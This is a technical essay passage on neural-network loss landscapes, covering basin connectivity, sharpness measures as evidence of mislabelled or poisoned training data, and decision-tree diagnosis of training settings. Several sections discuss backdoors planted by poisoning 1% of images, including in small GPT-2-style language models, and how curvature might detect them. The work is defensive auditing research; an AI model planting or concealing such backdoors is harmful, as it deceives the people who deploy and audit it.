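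When Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a network that had first memorised its data and later generalised, they found that the circuits for the general method had begun to form almost from the start of training. Memorisation determined nearly all the outputs at that stage, so the circuits were hard to detect from the loss. This differs from the usual account, in which the network settles in a memorising basin and eventually finds a way out to a general one. The essay compares the process to adding two valleys together, where an observer notices only the wider one while gradient descent moves down both. Its author is unsure whether the same happens in large language models, which have far less spare capacity relative to their data.

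One way to defend the link between basins and algorithms is to define basins more strictly. Under this definition, two networks share a basin only if they have the same internal circuits and differ by a symmetry, so a network that is slowly building a second method passes through dozens of basins. This makes the link true by definition, but it doesn't help an examiner, who can measure the loss but can't see where such basins begin and end.

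Another reply cites the two connectivity papers as evidence that models share a basin if and only if they generalise alike. That overstates both. As a further comment points out, Lubana and colleagues joined dissimilar networks by curved paths, so the evidence concerns straight paths alone. The "only if" also needs the converse, which they do not claim. (The same commenter questioned their proof that a curved path always exists, and concluded that it needs a layer with two hidden units for every training example. Their experiments found curved paths in much smaller networks.)

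*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports that the loss stayed below 0.0015 along a path between two separately trained networks that had both grokked addition modulo 97. Since both networks had already generalised, the result doesn't show whether memorising and general solutions lie in separate regions.

The essay's argument and the connectivity experiments are compatible. A loss barrier between two models can reveal that they currently rely on different rules, as the BERT clusters suggest. But a partly built method that has little influence on a model's outputs will also have little influence on the loss, so the absence of a barrier doesn't rule out such a method.

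### Larger language models

Nobody appears to have repeated the BERT experiment on a current large language model, and there are reasons to doubt the clusters would reappear. Juneja and colleagues repeated it with RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but more pre-training. The barriers were about as large as BERT's, but the models did not form clear clusters, and they did better on HANS. Training BERT's final layer alone before fine-tuning the rest shrank the gaps and mostly removed the clusters. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights as generally staying in the same basin.

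In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) offer a possible reason. They adapted 18 language models, the largest with about 27 billion weights, by training small added components called adapters. For each input, they measured how adaptation changed the model's internal signals. When they replaced these changes with their average, the same for every input, the models kept 85% of their improvement on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. Adaptation apparently drew mostly on abilities the models already had. If so, separate fine-tuning runs have less room to learn different rules, though this is an inference from the adapter results, and the experiment did not test for barriers.

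The figure fell to 74% when the task was an arbitrary cipher or lookup table. A model could learn the rule for such a task only from the fine-tuning data, so these tasks would be a good place to look for separate clusters in large models.

The choice of loss probably matters at this scale too. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) define a "basin" as a region where random changes to the weights barely affect performance. They report that pre-training creates a basin for basic abilities, and that later fine-tuning creates others for safety, mathematics and coding. An examiner could therefore find two models well connected when measuring the loss on general text, but find a barrier between them when measuring it on safety or mathematics.

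## Sharpness as a sign of mislabelled, misleading or poisoned training data

An examiner may care more about whether the training data were sound than about the developer's learning rate. Some images may have wrong labels, contain a cue that gives away the answer, or include a pattern planted to create a backdoor. Such data can leave test accuracy almost unchanged, so researchers have looked for traces of them in the loss around the trained weights.

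### Why bad data might change the loss around a model

Suppose one of the 5,000 frog images in CIFAR-10's training set is labelled "truck". A change to the weights that helps the network recognise one frog usually helps it recognise the others, but training on the mislabelled one moves the weights the opposite way. To fit that image, the network has to learn something peculiar to it, such as its background, while still classifying the rest as frogs.

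The gradient on the full training set is the average of the gradients on single examples, so opposing pulls cancel out. Gradient coherence measures how much is left after this cancelling. If gᵢ is the gradient on example i, and g is the average over all N examples, then

coherence = ‖g‖² / [(1/N) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖²]

If two examples both have the gradient (1, 0), the average gradient is also (1, 0) and coherence is 1. If their gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the average is zero and coherence is 0, although the loss on each example is as steep as before. Unrelated gradients such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) fall in between, with a coherence of ½.

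Tan and colleagues calculate how this affects a simple form of sharpness, the radius ρ multiplied by the length of the gradient. On the full dataset, it depends only on the average gradient. On small random batches, less of the individual gradients cancels. With batches of B examples, the average squared sharpness of a batch exceeds the squared sharpness of the full dataset by

ρ² · (N − B)/(B(N − 1)) · (1 − coherence) · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖²

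For the two opposing examples and batches of one, this comes to ρ². The full dataset looks perfectly flat, while every batch has a sharpness of ρ. In a large dataset, the excess is roughly proportional to 1/B, so smaller batches make it easier to detect.

The formula is exact, but its link to bad data depends on Tan and colleagues' assumption that bad data produce low coherence, for which they cite experiments. The effect also disappears if a network fits every example perfectly, because each individual gradient is then zero and so are the batch gradients.

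Wrong labels do not always change curvature. For a linear model with squared-error loss, ½(w·x − y)², the Hessian is xxᵀ, which does not contain the label y, so changing the labels leaves the curvature unchanged. In a deep network, labels do affect curvature because they shape how the network responds to its inputs, but experiments are needed to determine whether wrong labels raise it.

### How directional sharpness works

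Tan and colleagues designed a measure, directional sharpness, to pick up what a single measurement on the full dataset misses. It starts from the finished network and repeats three steps, usually ten times:

1. Draw a random batch of 16 training examples.
2. Record the loss L on that batch and its sharpness s (an adaptive version of the gradient measure above).
3. Update the weights with one small step of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), using the same batch.

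Each round gives a ratio r = s²/L. Directional sharpness is the standard deviation of log r over all rounds. It is zero if r is the same every time and about 1.2 if r alternates between 1 and 10.

Despite its name, the measure depends on how much the ratio varies from round to round, not on how steep the loss is overall. Doubling s in every round would add the same amount to each logarithm and leave the standard deviation unchanged.

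The reasoning is that a network in a wide, flat region should stay there during the SAM steps, while one in a narrow region gets pushed towards steeper areas nearby. But r can also jump because each round uses a new batch. One badly fitted image among fifteen well-fitted ones could raise it sharply even if the weights hardly moved. The published comparisons do not separate these two causes, but repeating the procedure without the SAM steps could.

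A theorem supports only part of the reasoning, so the case for directional sharpness depends on the experiments. Under certain assumptions, if a network is near a minimum that is stable under SAM, the expected value of s² stays below a fixed ceiling. Exponential growth in that value therefore means the minimum is unstable. But an unstable minimum might not show such growth, especially within ten steps. A ceiling on s² also does not limit the standard deviation of a logarithm, since s² could swing between 0.1 and 0.0001 while staying below a ceiling of 1.

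### Networks trained on clean data

Tan and colleagues first checked whether directional sharpness predicts the generalisation gap on clean data. They trained 1,152 networks, covering every combination of four models (three sizes of VGG on CIFAR-10 and a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100), four optimisers, four learning rates for each optimiser, two levels of weight decay, three batch sizes and three dropout rates. They trained each network to a loss of 0.01 and discarded those that did not reach it within 200 passes through the data.

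Directional sharpness had a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.902 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.601 for worst-case sharpness. The difference was smaller with Kendall's correlation, at 0.702 against 0.577, which means directional sharpness put about 85% of pairs in the right order and worst-case sharpness 79%. Some of this difference could come from distinguishing CIFAR-100 networks, which tend to have larger gaps, from CIFAR-10 networks. But directional sharpness also scored higher, at 0.694 against 0.552, when comparing networks that differed in one hyperparameter at a time.

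It was also much faster to compute, taking 0.21 seconds with five batches of 8 images, compared with 0.92 seconds for test accuracy and 210 seconds for worst-case sharpness. That speed makes a cryptographic proof of the value conceivable. For a VGG-11 network, the proof is estimated to take 89 minutes, compared with more than 13 years to prove that the whole training run followed a stated procedure.

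These results support using directional sharpness to predict performance, but they complicate using it to detect bad data. All the networks in the grid were trained on clean images, and their directional sharpness still varied with the training recipe, so a high value may be due to the recipe rather than the data.

### Matched pairs of good and bad training runs

To test whether sharpness can reveal bad training data, Tan and colleagues trained pairs of networks, one sound and one faulty, that looked equally accurate to an examiner. They then divided the sound network's sharpness by the faulty one's, so a ratio well below 1 means that sharpness distinguishes the two. For instance, a ratio of 0.177 means that the faulty network was 5.6 times as sharp.

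For the mislabelled data, they gave 10% of CIFAR-10 images a random wrong label and stopped training both VGG-16 networks at 90% training accuracy. For the misleading data, half the training images had a square in one corner whose colour matched the class. For the backdoor, they poisoned 1% of the images. "Static" in the table is the adaptive gradient measure on the full dataset, without SAM steps.

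| What was wrong with the second network | Directional ratio | Static ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong labels, stopped at 90% training accuracy | 0.177 | 0.991 |
| 10% wrong labels, trained for 200 passes | 0.289 | 0.560 |
| 5% wrong labels | 0.079 | 0.546 |
| 1% wrong labels | 0.122 | 0.676 |
| Coloured square that matched the class | 0.084 | 0.963 |
| Backdoor, VGG-16 | 0.061 | 0.587 |
| Backdoor, ResNet-18 | 0.253 | 0.972 |
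| Backdoor, small language model | 0.053 | 0.630 |
| Nothing wrong with the data; SGD instead of SAM | 0.240 | 0.812 |

Directional sharpness separated every pair more widely than static sharpness, which barely distinguished the first pair. A network trained with only 1% of labels wrong still scored about eight times as high as the sound one. The language models were four-layer networks in the style of GPT-2, far smaller than commercial models, but they show that the effect is not limited to images.

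Both networks in the last row were trained on clean data, but the one trained with plain SGD scored about four times as high as the one trained with SAM. Adding 10% label noise made a smaller difference than that in one pair and only a slightly larger one in the other. An examiner who didn't know the optimiser could therefore mistake an ordinary SGD network for one trained on bad labels.

The size of the ratio also does not show how bad the data were. Networks with 1% wrong labels stood out more clearly than those with 10%. The training runs differed in other ways too, but an examiner would face the same difficulty.

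Each ratio comes from a single pair, without repeated runs or error bars, and each directional score uses about 160 images, so it is hard to know how much two sound networks would differ by chance. The static results suggest that this variation can matter. Static sharpness was lower for the sound network in all 13 pairs that Tan and colleagues report in this series, including four not listed here, but the order was reversed in a separate comparison of SAM with SGD, described below.

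The examiner in these experiments also knew which network in each pair was sound. An examiner with a single unfamiliar network has only its sharpness value, with nothing to compare it to. Tan and colleagues accept that no universal threshold exists and recommend setting one using reference networks of known quality on the same kind of task. They do not report how often such a threshold would wrongly flag a sound network.

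The most generous assumption is that the examiner had the clean training set for every measurement, with correct labels and no planted patterns, rather than the altered data the faulty network learned from. An examiner could be in this position if a developer claimed to have used a public dataset but had trained on a corrupted copy. An examiner who received the corrupted copy would be measuring something else, so these ratios might not hold.

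Correct labels also allow a simpler check. A network that has memorised wrong labels will misclassify those images on the clean dataset, and one pass through the data is enough to detect this. The comparison includes test accuracy but not error or loss on the clean training images, so it does not show how much directional sharpness would add to those two measures.

### An SGD model passed off as a SAM model

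A developer might also train a model with SGD but claim to have used SAM, which takes about twice as much computation. To test this case, Tan and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network with each method on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the data.

| Training | Generalisation gap | Static sharpness | Directional sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.205 | 0.195 | 1.123 |
| SGD | 0.273 | 0.170 | 5.711 |

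Static sharpness was lower for the SGD network, which had the larger generalisation gap, so it ranked the two networks wrongly. Directional sharpness ranked them correctly throughout the last 50 passes. If the logarithm is natural, a standard deviation of 1.123 means the ratio r typically varied by a factor of about 3, and one of 5.711 means a factor of about 300.

The measure is well suited to this task because it tests whether a network stays put under SAM steps, and a SAM-trained network has already settled under them. The comparison omits SGD with a larger learning rate or smaller batches, which might score closer to 1 than to 6. The grid of 1,152 networks included many trained with SGD and many with SAM, so comparing their scores would test the claim much better than one pair does. The published results from the grid cover only the correlation with the generalisation gap.

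### Why studies disagree about backdoors

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) report in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* that planting a backdoor makes a network sharper. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of trigger and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. After about 100 epochs, it was clearly higher in the backdoored networks than in a clean one. In eight finished networks, each with a different backdoor, the eigenvalue ranged from 514 to 718.

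Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found no such pattern in *BackdoorBench*. They used the same dataset and type of network, and calculated the Hessian on 1,024 images. On clean images, most backdoored networks were fairly flat. On images with the trigger, some were even flatter and others were very sharp, depending on the attack. Attacks whose triggers differ from image to image tended to produce sharp networks, but so did BadNets, a simple attack that adds the same small patch to every image.

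The two groups measured the loss on different data. Karim and colleagues included images with the trigger but kept their original, correct labels. A backdoored network misclassifies these images because the backdoor makes it give the attacker's answer. Its loss on them is therefore high, and some terms in the Hessian that vanish when a network fits its data become large. A clean network mostly ignores the trigger and classifies the same images correctly.

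Wu and colleagues measured sharpness separately on clean and triggered images, and apparently kept the attacker's labels on the triggered ones. They note that the measurement on triggered images stops making sense once a defence has removed the backdoor, because the network is no longer at a minimum for the poisoned data. Before the defence, the network fits the attacker's labels well, so there is no general reason to expect it to look sharp.

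| Measurement | Images with the trigger | Result for backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|
| Karim and colleagues | Included, with correct labels | Sharper than a clean network |
| Wu and colleagues, clean images | None | Mostly flat |
| Wu and colleagues, poisoned images | All, apparently with the attacker's labels | Flat or sharp, depending on the attack |
| Tan and colleagues | None | Higher directional and static sharpness than a clean network |

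The difference in data also helps explain why the two groups got opposite results with adversarial neuron pruning, a defence that disables the units that seem to carry the backdoor. When they used it against BadNets, Karim and colleagues saw the largest eigenvalue fall from 574 to 8.4 as the attack's success rate fell from 100% to about 7%, but Wu and colleagues saw sharpness rise. Once the backdoor is gone, the network classifies triggered images correctly, which matches the labels Karim and colleagues used but not those Wu and colleagues used. However, the choice of labels can't explain why sharpness also rose on clean images.

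A curvature test would be useful when the examiner doesn't know the trigger and has only clean images. An examiner who has images with the trigger can already detect the backdoor from the network's answers to them. On clean images, Tan and colleagues found large differences, while Wu and colleagues found most networks flat, with one exception whose largest eigenvalue was 176. These findings may be compatible, since the measures differ and Wu and colleagues give no figures for a clean network. The two results are not enough to support a general test.

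The coherence explanation also fits backdoors less well than wrong labels. During training, Wu and colleagues tracked the square of each weight's average gradient across examples, divided by the gradient's variance. If this ratio is q, the weight's coherence is q/(1 + q), so the two rise together. The ratio was much higher for poisoned images than for clean ones, especially early on. That makes sense, because every poisoned image trains the network to predict the same class. Tan and colleagues cite a study by Yuan and colleagues that found more scattered gradients within the class the attacker had chosen. Both findings can be true if the poisoned images' gradients are similar to one another but differ from those of genuine members of that class.

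### Memorised examples are sharp alone and flat on average

A mislabelled image is one kind of example that a model can only memorise. Garg and colleagues (2023) found that the loss on a single memorised example curves sharply. A small change to the relevant weights destroys the memory, and the loss on that example rises steeply. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, starts from this finding in *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*.

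Averaging curvature over many examples makes a direction that is sharp for only one memorised example look flat. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples. One direction in weight space changes the loss on only a single memorised example, where its curvature is 100. Another changes the loss on every example, with a curvature of 1 on each. Averaged over the dataset, the first direction has a curvature of 100/10,000 = 0.01, while the second still has a curvature of 1.

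Goodfire tested this by removing low-curvature components from models' weights. It trained vision transformers on images, 10% of which had random labels. The edit reduced the share of random labels the models reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The share of those images they labelled correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, and validation accuracy rose from 67% to 71.7%. In language models, the edit cut performance on pure memorisation tasks to between 3% and 16% of its original level but left logical reasoning largely intact.

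So wrong labels do affect the weights, but in the flattest directions, which the largest eigenvalue does not measure. An examiner might try the same edit on an unfamiliar model and see whether it labels its training images more accurately. Goodfire did not test this as a way of detecting bad data. The researchers already knew which labels were wrong and used a small set of known memorised examples to decide how much to remove. The edit also damaged arithmetic and factual recall, which a model can learn from good data, so low-curvature content is not in itself a sign of bad data.

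If memorised examples are sharp when measured alone, sharpness might reveal whether a particular example was in the training data. Tan and colleagues tested this on a VGG-16 network with 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images, calculating directional sharpness for each image as though it were the whole dataset. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the score correctly ranks a random training image against a random test image, was 0.556. Guessing would give 0.5. Static sharpness reached 0.532 and the loss 0.490.

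With 1,000 images in each group, chance would typically move an AUC by about 0.013. The directional measure is therefore probably better than guessing, but its advantage over static sharpness is less certain. Even when the threshold was chosen using the true labels to maximise accuracy, the measure classified only 57% of the images correctly, which is far too low to support a claim that a developer used a particular photograph.

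### How the amount of data changes the volume of a minimum

The amount of training data affects the loss around a model even when every label is correct. Each new example adds a condition the weights must meet, so the set of weights that fits all the examples can shrink but cannot grow.

A linear model with two weights and squared-error loss shows why this does not always appear as greater sharpness. Suppose the only training input is (1, 0). The loss depends only on the first weight, so the Hessian's eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and the region of low loss is an endless strip. If the developer adds a second input, (0, 1), that the model can also fit, both eigenvalues of the averaged loss become ½. The region where the loss is below 0.01 is now a circle of radius 0.2.

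Adding the example cut the minimum's volume, here an area, from infinity to about 0.13. But the largest eigenvalue fell by half, so the minimum became flatter by that measure, and the trace stayed at 1. Adding a second copy of the first input instead would have changed none of the three measures.

A small volume can therefore result from measuring on many varied examples, which are normally good for performance, rather than from the network memorising bad ones. Measuring two networks on the same examples avoids this ambiguity. But in the linear model the Hessian depends only on the inputs used for the measurement, so two networks that both fit those examples would have exactly the same volume, however much data their developers had used. Deep networks may differ in volume on the same examples, but the examiner would need reference networks trained on known amounts of data to infer a dataset's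 size from that difference.

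## Combining measures to diagnose an unknown training configuration

Sharpness and path connectivity each respond to several training properties, so a single value is rarely enough to identify any one of them. Combining the measures can help if two faults produce the same sharpness but different connectivity. Researchers first mapped how the measures vary together, then used the map to build a method that diagnoses networks from the measures alone.

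### A map of training regimes

In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of networks across grids of configurations, each a combination of network size, data and optimiser settings. Their main grid varied the width and batch size of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with five runs of each combination. They borrowed the terms "temperature" and "load" from statistical physics. Temperature is the amount of noise in training, which rises with smaller batches, larger learning rates or stronger weight decay. Load is how hard the data are to fit for a network of that size, which rises with narrower networks, more data or more wrong labels.

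Alongside the training loss, they measured sharpness, connectivity and the similarity of outputs. For connectivity, they joined two runs of the same configuration by a curved path, using Garipov and colleagues' method. They then found the point w* on the path where the training error differs most from the average of the two ends:

connectivity = ½[E(w₁) + E(w₂)] − E(w*)

Here E is the training error in percent. Connectivity has the opposite sign to the loss barrier, so a negative value means there is a barrier. If both networks have an error of 2% and the error along the path reaches 12%, connectivity is −10. A value near zero means the path is flat. If both networks have an error of 30% and the error along the path dips to 18%, connectivity is +12. A large positive value suggests poor training, because the search for a path found better weights than training did.

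Tian and colleagues showed that this search can miss paths that a slower method finds. That matters less for diagnosis than for claims about the true shape of the loss, provided the search consistently misses paths on the same kinds of network.

### How to compare the outputs of two networks

The similarity measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019. Both networks process the same examples, and the examiner subtracts each network's average output. For every pair of examples i and j, the examiner then multiplies the network's outputs for i by its outputs for j, class by class, and adds up the products. The total, Kᵢⱼ, is large when the network responds to the two examples in the same way. With K for one network and K′ for the other,

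CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ K′ᵢⱼ²)

The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a network with a single output gives 1, 1, −1 and −1 for four images. A second network that gives 3, 3, −3 and −3 has a similarity of 1 to the first, because overall scale doesn't matter. One that gives 1, 1, 1 and −3 sets only the last image apart, and its similarity to the first is ⅓. One that gives 1, −1, 1 and −1 groups the images in an unrelated way, and its similarity to the first is 0.

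CKA compares responses to examples, so the order of the hidden units doesn't affect it. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), CKA detected the similarity between networks that differed only in random seed, which several earlier measures had missed.

It has weaknesses as a basis for thresholds. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that rescaling or duplicating some features can change the value. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that the usual estimate is biased when it uses too few examples or too few units. An examiner should therefore compare only values calculated at the same layer and on the same number of examples. Yang and colleagues used the final outputs on blends of training images. On the original images, two networks with almost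 no training error would look alike because both were right.

### The regimes

Yang and colleagues found that these measures divide the grid into four regimes, one of which has two parts.

| Regime | Typical network | Training loss and sharpness | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Narrow, with noisy training | High | Negative |
| II | Wide, with noisy training | High | Positive |
| III | Narrow, with less noise | Low | Negative |
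| IV-A | Wide, with less noise | Low | Near zero; outputs less similar |
| IV-B | Wider than IV-A, or with somewhat more noise | Low | Near zero; outputs more similar |

The boundaries between the noisy regimes (I and II) and the others are abrupt, with training loss falling more than tenfold, whereas IV-A changes gradually into IV-B, which has the best test accuracy. Networks in III do worse on test images than those in IV-A, and connectivity can separate these two regimes although sharpness can't.

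The amount and quality of the training data also produce different combinations of measurements. With more training images, networks became sharper and less well connected, but their outputs became more similar. Wrong labels also reduced connectivity, but they barely changed the Hessian trace once the training loss was low, so an examiner who relied on the trace would miss them.

Batch size can also affect sharpness in opposite directions, depending on the training setup. In networks trained with wrong labels at a constant learning rate, larger batches gave a smaller Hessian trace, which indicates a flatter loss. When Yang and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training on clean labels, larger batches made networks in regime IV-A sharper, as Keskar and colleagues had found.

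### How MD tree works

Zhou and colleagues turned this map into a diagnostic method called MD tree (model-diagnostic tree). They used ResNet-18 networks with 13 widths, 13 batch sizes (16 to 1,024) and 10 amounts of data (10% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images), giving 1,690 configurations with five random seeds each. They trained the tree on networks from this collection and tested it on a second collection with the same configurations but 10% wrong labels.

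The method diagnoses whether the batch size was too large or too small, and whether the batch size or the network size was the bigger problem. The correct diagnosis depends on how much a developer could reduce validation error by changing one setting, which Zhou and colleagues call room for improvement.

Suppose a network trained with batches of 256 has a validation error of 20%. With everything else unchanged, the best smaller batch size would give 15% and the best larger one 19%. The batch size was too large, because reducing it would remove five points of error and increasing it would remove only one. If a wider network with the same batch size would reach 12%, network size was the bigger problem. Calculating these gains requires retraining with other settings, but the tree has to predict which gain is larger without those results.

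The tree always uses training error first, then connectivity, and finally sharpness or similarity. Zhou and colleagues chose this order because training error and connectivity change abruptly between regimes, while similarity changes gradually. The tree learns only the thresholds, which are adjusted from the top down to classify as many of the example networks correctly as possible.

Fixing the order in which a decision tree checks the measures helps when examples are scarce. An ordinary tree learns this order from the examples, so it can fit chance patterns in a small sample. With 12 examples, MD tree scored 12.71 points higher than an ordinary tree using the same measures.

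### One network's route through the tree

The network mentioned near the start misclassified 17.68% of its training images and 28.00% of its validation images. The examiner wants to know whether the developer should have made it larger or changed the batch size. The error rates show that it underfits, meaning it hasn't learned even its training data well, but either too small a network or a poorly chosen batch size could cause that. Another network in the study, with a validation error of 24.19%, also underfits.

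The tree first places both networks in the branch for high training error. It then checks the connectivity between each network and another run of the same configuration. The network with 28.00% validation error is poorly connected, so the tree identifies its size as the problem. The other is well connected, so the tree identifies the batch size as the problem. Both diagnoses are correct according to the room-for-improvement figures. They also fit the regime map, in which narrow, noisily trained networks are poorly connected and wide ones are not.

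Sharpness becomes useful for determining whether the batch size was too large or too small. For instance, if a network is both poorly connected and sharp, the decision tree classifies its batch size as too large.

Networks that overfit, fitting their training data but doing badly on new images, can need a different measure. Zhou and colleagues compare two such networks in a variant of the task where the goal is to determine whether the batch size or the amount of data was at fault. The batch size was at fault in the sharper network, while the network whose outputs were less similar across runs had too little data.

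### How often the diagnosis was right

The table gives MD tree's accuracy on the collection with 10% wrong labels.

| Question | What the tree learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size too large or too small | 96 configurations | 87.7% |
| Batch size too large or too small | 12 configurations | 76.64% |
| Batch size too large or too small | Only networks with up to 0.01 million weights | 82.56% |
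| Batch size too large or too small | Only networks trained on up to 5,000 images | 75.90% |
| Network size or batch size the worse fault | 160 configurations | 74.11% |
| Network size or batch size the worse fault | Only networks trained on up to 5,000 images | 78.17% |

On the batch-size question, with 96 examples, MD tree led an ordinary decision tree that used training and validation figures by 14.88 points. On the question of which fault was worse, with 160 examples, it led by 18.31 points. The ordinary tree scored about 56% on this second question, little better than a coin toss if the two answers were equally common.

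For the batch-size question, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the measures merely reveal how wide a network is. They gave an ordinary decision tree the number of weights and the amount of data as well as the validation figures. MD tree still did better, which suggests that the measures reveal more than width.

Retraining with the batch size changed in the direction MD tree recommended, by the best possible amount, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 5.52 points on average. The gain was 4.63 points with the validation-based diagnosis, 3.50 with a random direction and 5.83 with a perfect diagnosis. When the batch size moved by only one step on the grid, MD tree's advantage over the validation-based diagnosis nearly disappeared (1.34 points against 1.24).

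### From small networks to large ones, and to transformers

The decision tree trained only on tiny networks was tested on networks with up to 44.66 million weights. Its 82.56% accuracy is an average over all the test networks, including small ones, so it doesn't measure accuracy on large networks alone. Accuracy rose from 82.82% to 91.28% when the training examples began to include networks with 0.10 million weights. The tiniest networks almost always have negative connectivity, so a tree trained only on them can't learn where to put the connectivity threshold.

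The largest network Zhou and colleagues tested has about 1/150 as many weights as the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Their evidence therefore doesn't support their conclusion that medium-sized networks are enough to diagnose extremely large ones.

A tree trained on ResNets was also tested on small vision transformers, which were trained on CIFAR-10 with different widths and batch sizes. It diagnosed batch size more accurately than the validation-based tree, whose thresholds failed because transformers have much higher error rates on such a small dataset. All the transformers fell into two of the first tree's four groups, which only the sharpness threshold separates. The experiment therefore supports using that threshold for transformers but hardly tests the rest of the tree.

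MD tree also beat the same baselines on networks trained with unequal numbers of images per class and on networks judged by their accuracy on corrupted images.

### What an outsider could repeat

These are the best results so far for inferring a training property from generalisation measures, but the tree's output is less informative than it seems. If the tree classifies the batch size as too large and the examiner knows that the best value was 128, six of the 13 batch sizes remain possible. If the examiner doesn't know the best value, the classification rules out only the smallest batch size on the grid. The tree also has no category for a correct batch size. Zhou and colleagues left out the 130 configurations with the best batch size for their width and data, so the tree would still classify a well-chosen batch size as too large or too small.

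Measurements that seem to point to batch size may reflect a different setting. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* reports that networks in the same regime have similar properties whether batch size, learning rate or another setting put them there. MD tree could single out batch size because no other optimiser setting varied in its collections. On a network of unknown origin, the same measurements might mean that the learning rate was too small, so it would be safer to conclude only that training had too little noise.

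Poor connectivity is ambiguous too. Yang and colleagues advise that a negative value points to either a network that is too small or bad data, but bad data is not a possible answer to MD tree's second question. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels in the test collection caused some of the tree's mistakes on that question.

The test networks were also very similar to the examples. In the main experiments, all of them were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the study's "dataset transfer" changed a tenth of the labels but kept the same images.

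The most serious obstacle is still that measuring similarity or connectivity requires a sibling network trained with the same recipe, which an outsider with one released model doesn't have. Each "example" in the study is a configuration with five trained networks, so 96 examples can represent 480 networks. The networks being diagnosed also had siblings.

Most releases contain a single training run, though some developers release several, as with MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models that differ in random seed. When only one run is available, making two copies of the model and training each a little further would not replace a second run. The copies would share nearly all of their history, and Frankle and colleagues' branching experiments suggest that they would be well connected whatever the original configuration was.

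Without a second model trained the same way, the examiner can measure training error and sharpness but not connectivity, which is needed to interpret sharpness. Zhou and colleagues check connectivity before sharpness in their decision tree because changing the amount of training noise can have opposite effects on sharpness in well-connected and poorly connected networks. An examiner who skips the connectivity check may get the batch size wrong in a consistent direction, which is worse than guessing.

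### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have extended the regime map more than the blind diagnosis. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* covers about 2,500 networks in 12 collections, including ResNets, vision transformers, small GPT-2 language models and networks that solve physics equations. The regimes appeared in every collection, but their boundaries moved with the architecture, the dataset and image augmentation. Lowering the learning rate during training also enlarged the well-trained regime in ResNets, because the batch size then made less difference. An examiner would therefore have to redraw the map for each kind of model and training recipe.

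(The study's definitions also swap the labels IV-A and IV-B, so anyone who combines it with the original map should go by the descriptions.)

For some models, the meaning of sharpness reverses. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, 2026) studied networks for scientific problems, such as predicting how a substance flows. In one experiment, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose steeply while the training loss was falling fastest. Some of these networks had eigenvalues above 1,000 or even 10,000, compared with about 10 for a ResNet-18.

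Other networks in the study sat in flat regions with high loss, where the gradients were too uninformative for the optimiser to make progress. In the original regime map, high loss goes with high sharpness. A rule learned from image classifiers could therefore mistake a well-trained scientific network for a failed one, or a failed one for a well-trained one.

Two approaches might remove the need for a sibling. The first is to predict connectivity from a single network's weights, using a reference collection of networks whose connectivity is already known. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* tried this with simple statistics of each layer's weights. It scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. For ResNet-18 networks, predictions of connectivity scored 0.81 on CIFAR-10 but −2.93 on CIFAR-100, far worse than predicting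 the average. Similarity was harder to predict on most datasets, with scores from 0.13 to 0.46.

The other approach surveys a wider area around one set of weights. The Landscaper package from Chen and colleagues calculates the loss on a grid of points along the most sharply curved directions. It finds every basin on the grid and measures its depth from the lowest point to the level where it merges with a neighbour. It then computes the saddle-minimum average distance (SMAD) by dividing each depth by the total range of the loss, multiplying by the basin's share of grid points, and averaging the results.

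Chen and colleagues tested SMAD on three image classifiers with deliberately different recipes.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | SMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underfit | 54.8% | 48.9% | 0.234 |
| Well trained | 98.6% | 87.9% | 0.130 |
| Overfit | 100% | 55.3% | 0.294 |

SMAD, which can be computed without a sibling network, was lowest for the well-trained network. But it was high for both kinds of failure, so an examiner would still need training accuracy to tell them apart. The recipes also differed in the amount of data, training length, dropout, weight decay and image augmentation all at once, so an examiner can't attribute a high value to any one of them from this comparison.

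## How hyperparameters and architecture confound the inference

An examiner may suspect that a sharp network was trained on wrong labels, but a small learning rate can make a network just as sharp. The learning rate is then a confounder, a second training property that changes the measure and can be mistaken for the one in question. Bayes' rule shows how much overlooking a confounder can distort the answer.

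Take some invented numbers. Developers trained 200 of every 1,000 models on noisy labels and the other 800 on clean ones. A sharp reading (sharpness above some threshold) occurs in 80% of the noisy-label models and 10% of the clean ones. That makes 160 noisy-label models and 80 clean models with a sharp reading, so the probability that such a model had noisy labels is

160 / (160 + 80) = 67%

Now suppose that half of the clean models used a small learning rate, which gives a sharp reading 70% of the time. Of these 400 models, 280 give a sharp reading, as do 40 of the other 400 clean models. The probability falls to

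160 / (160 + 280 + 40) = 33%

The test still detects noisy labels as often as before, but far more clean models now set it off.

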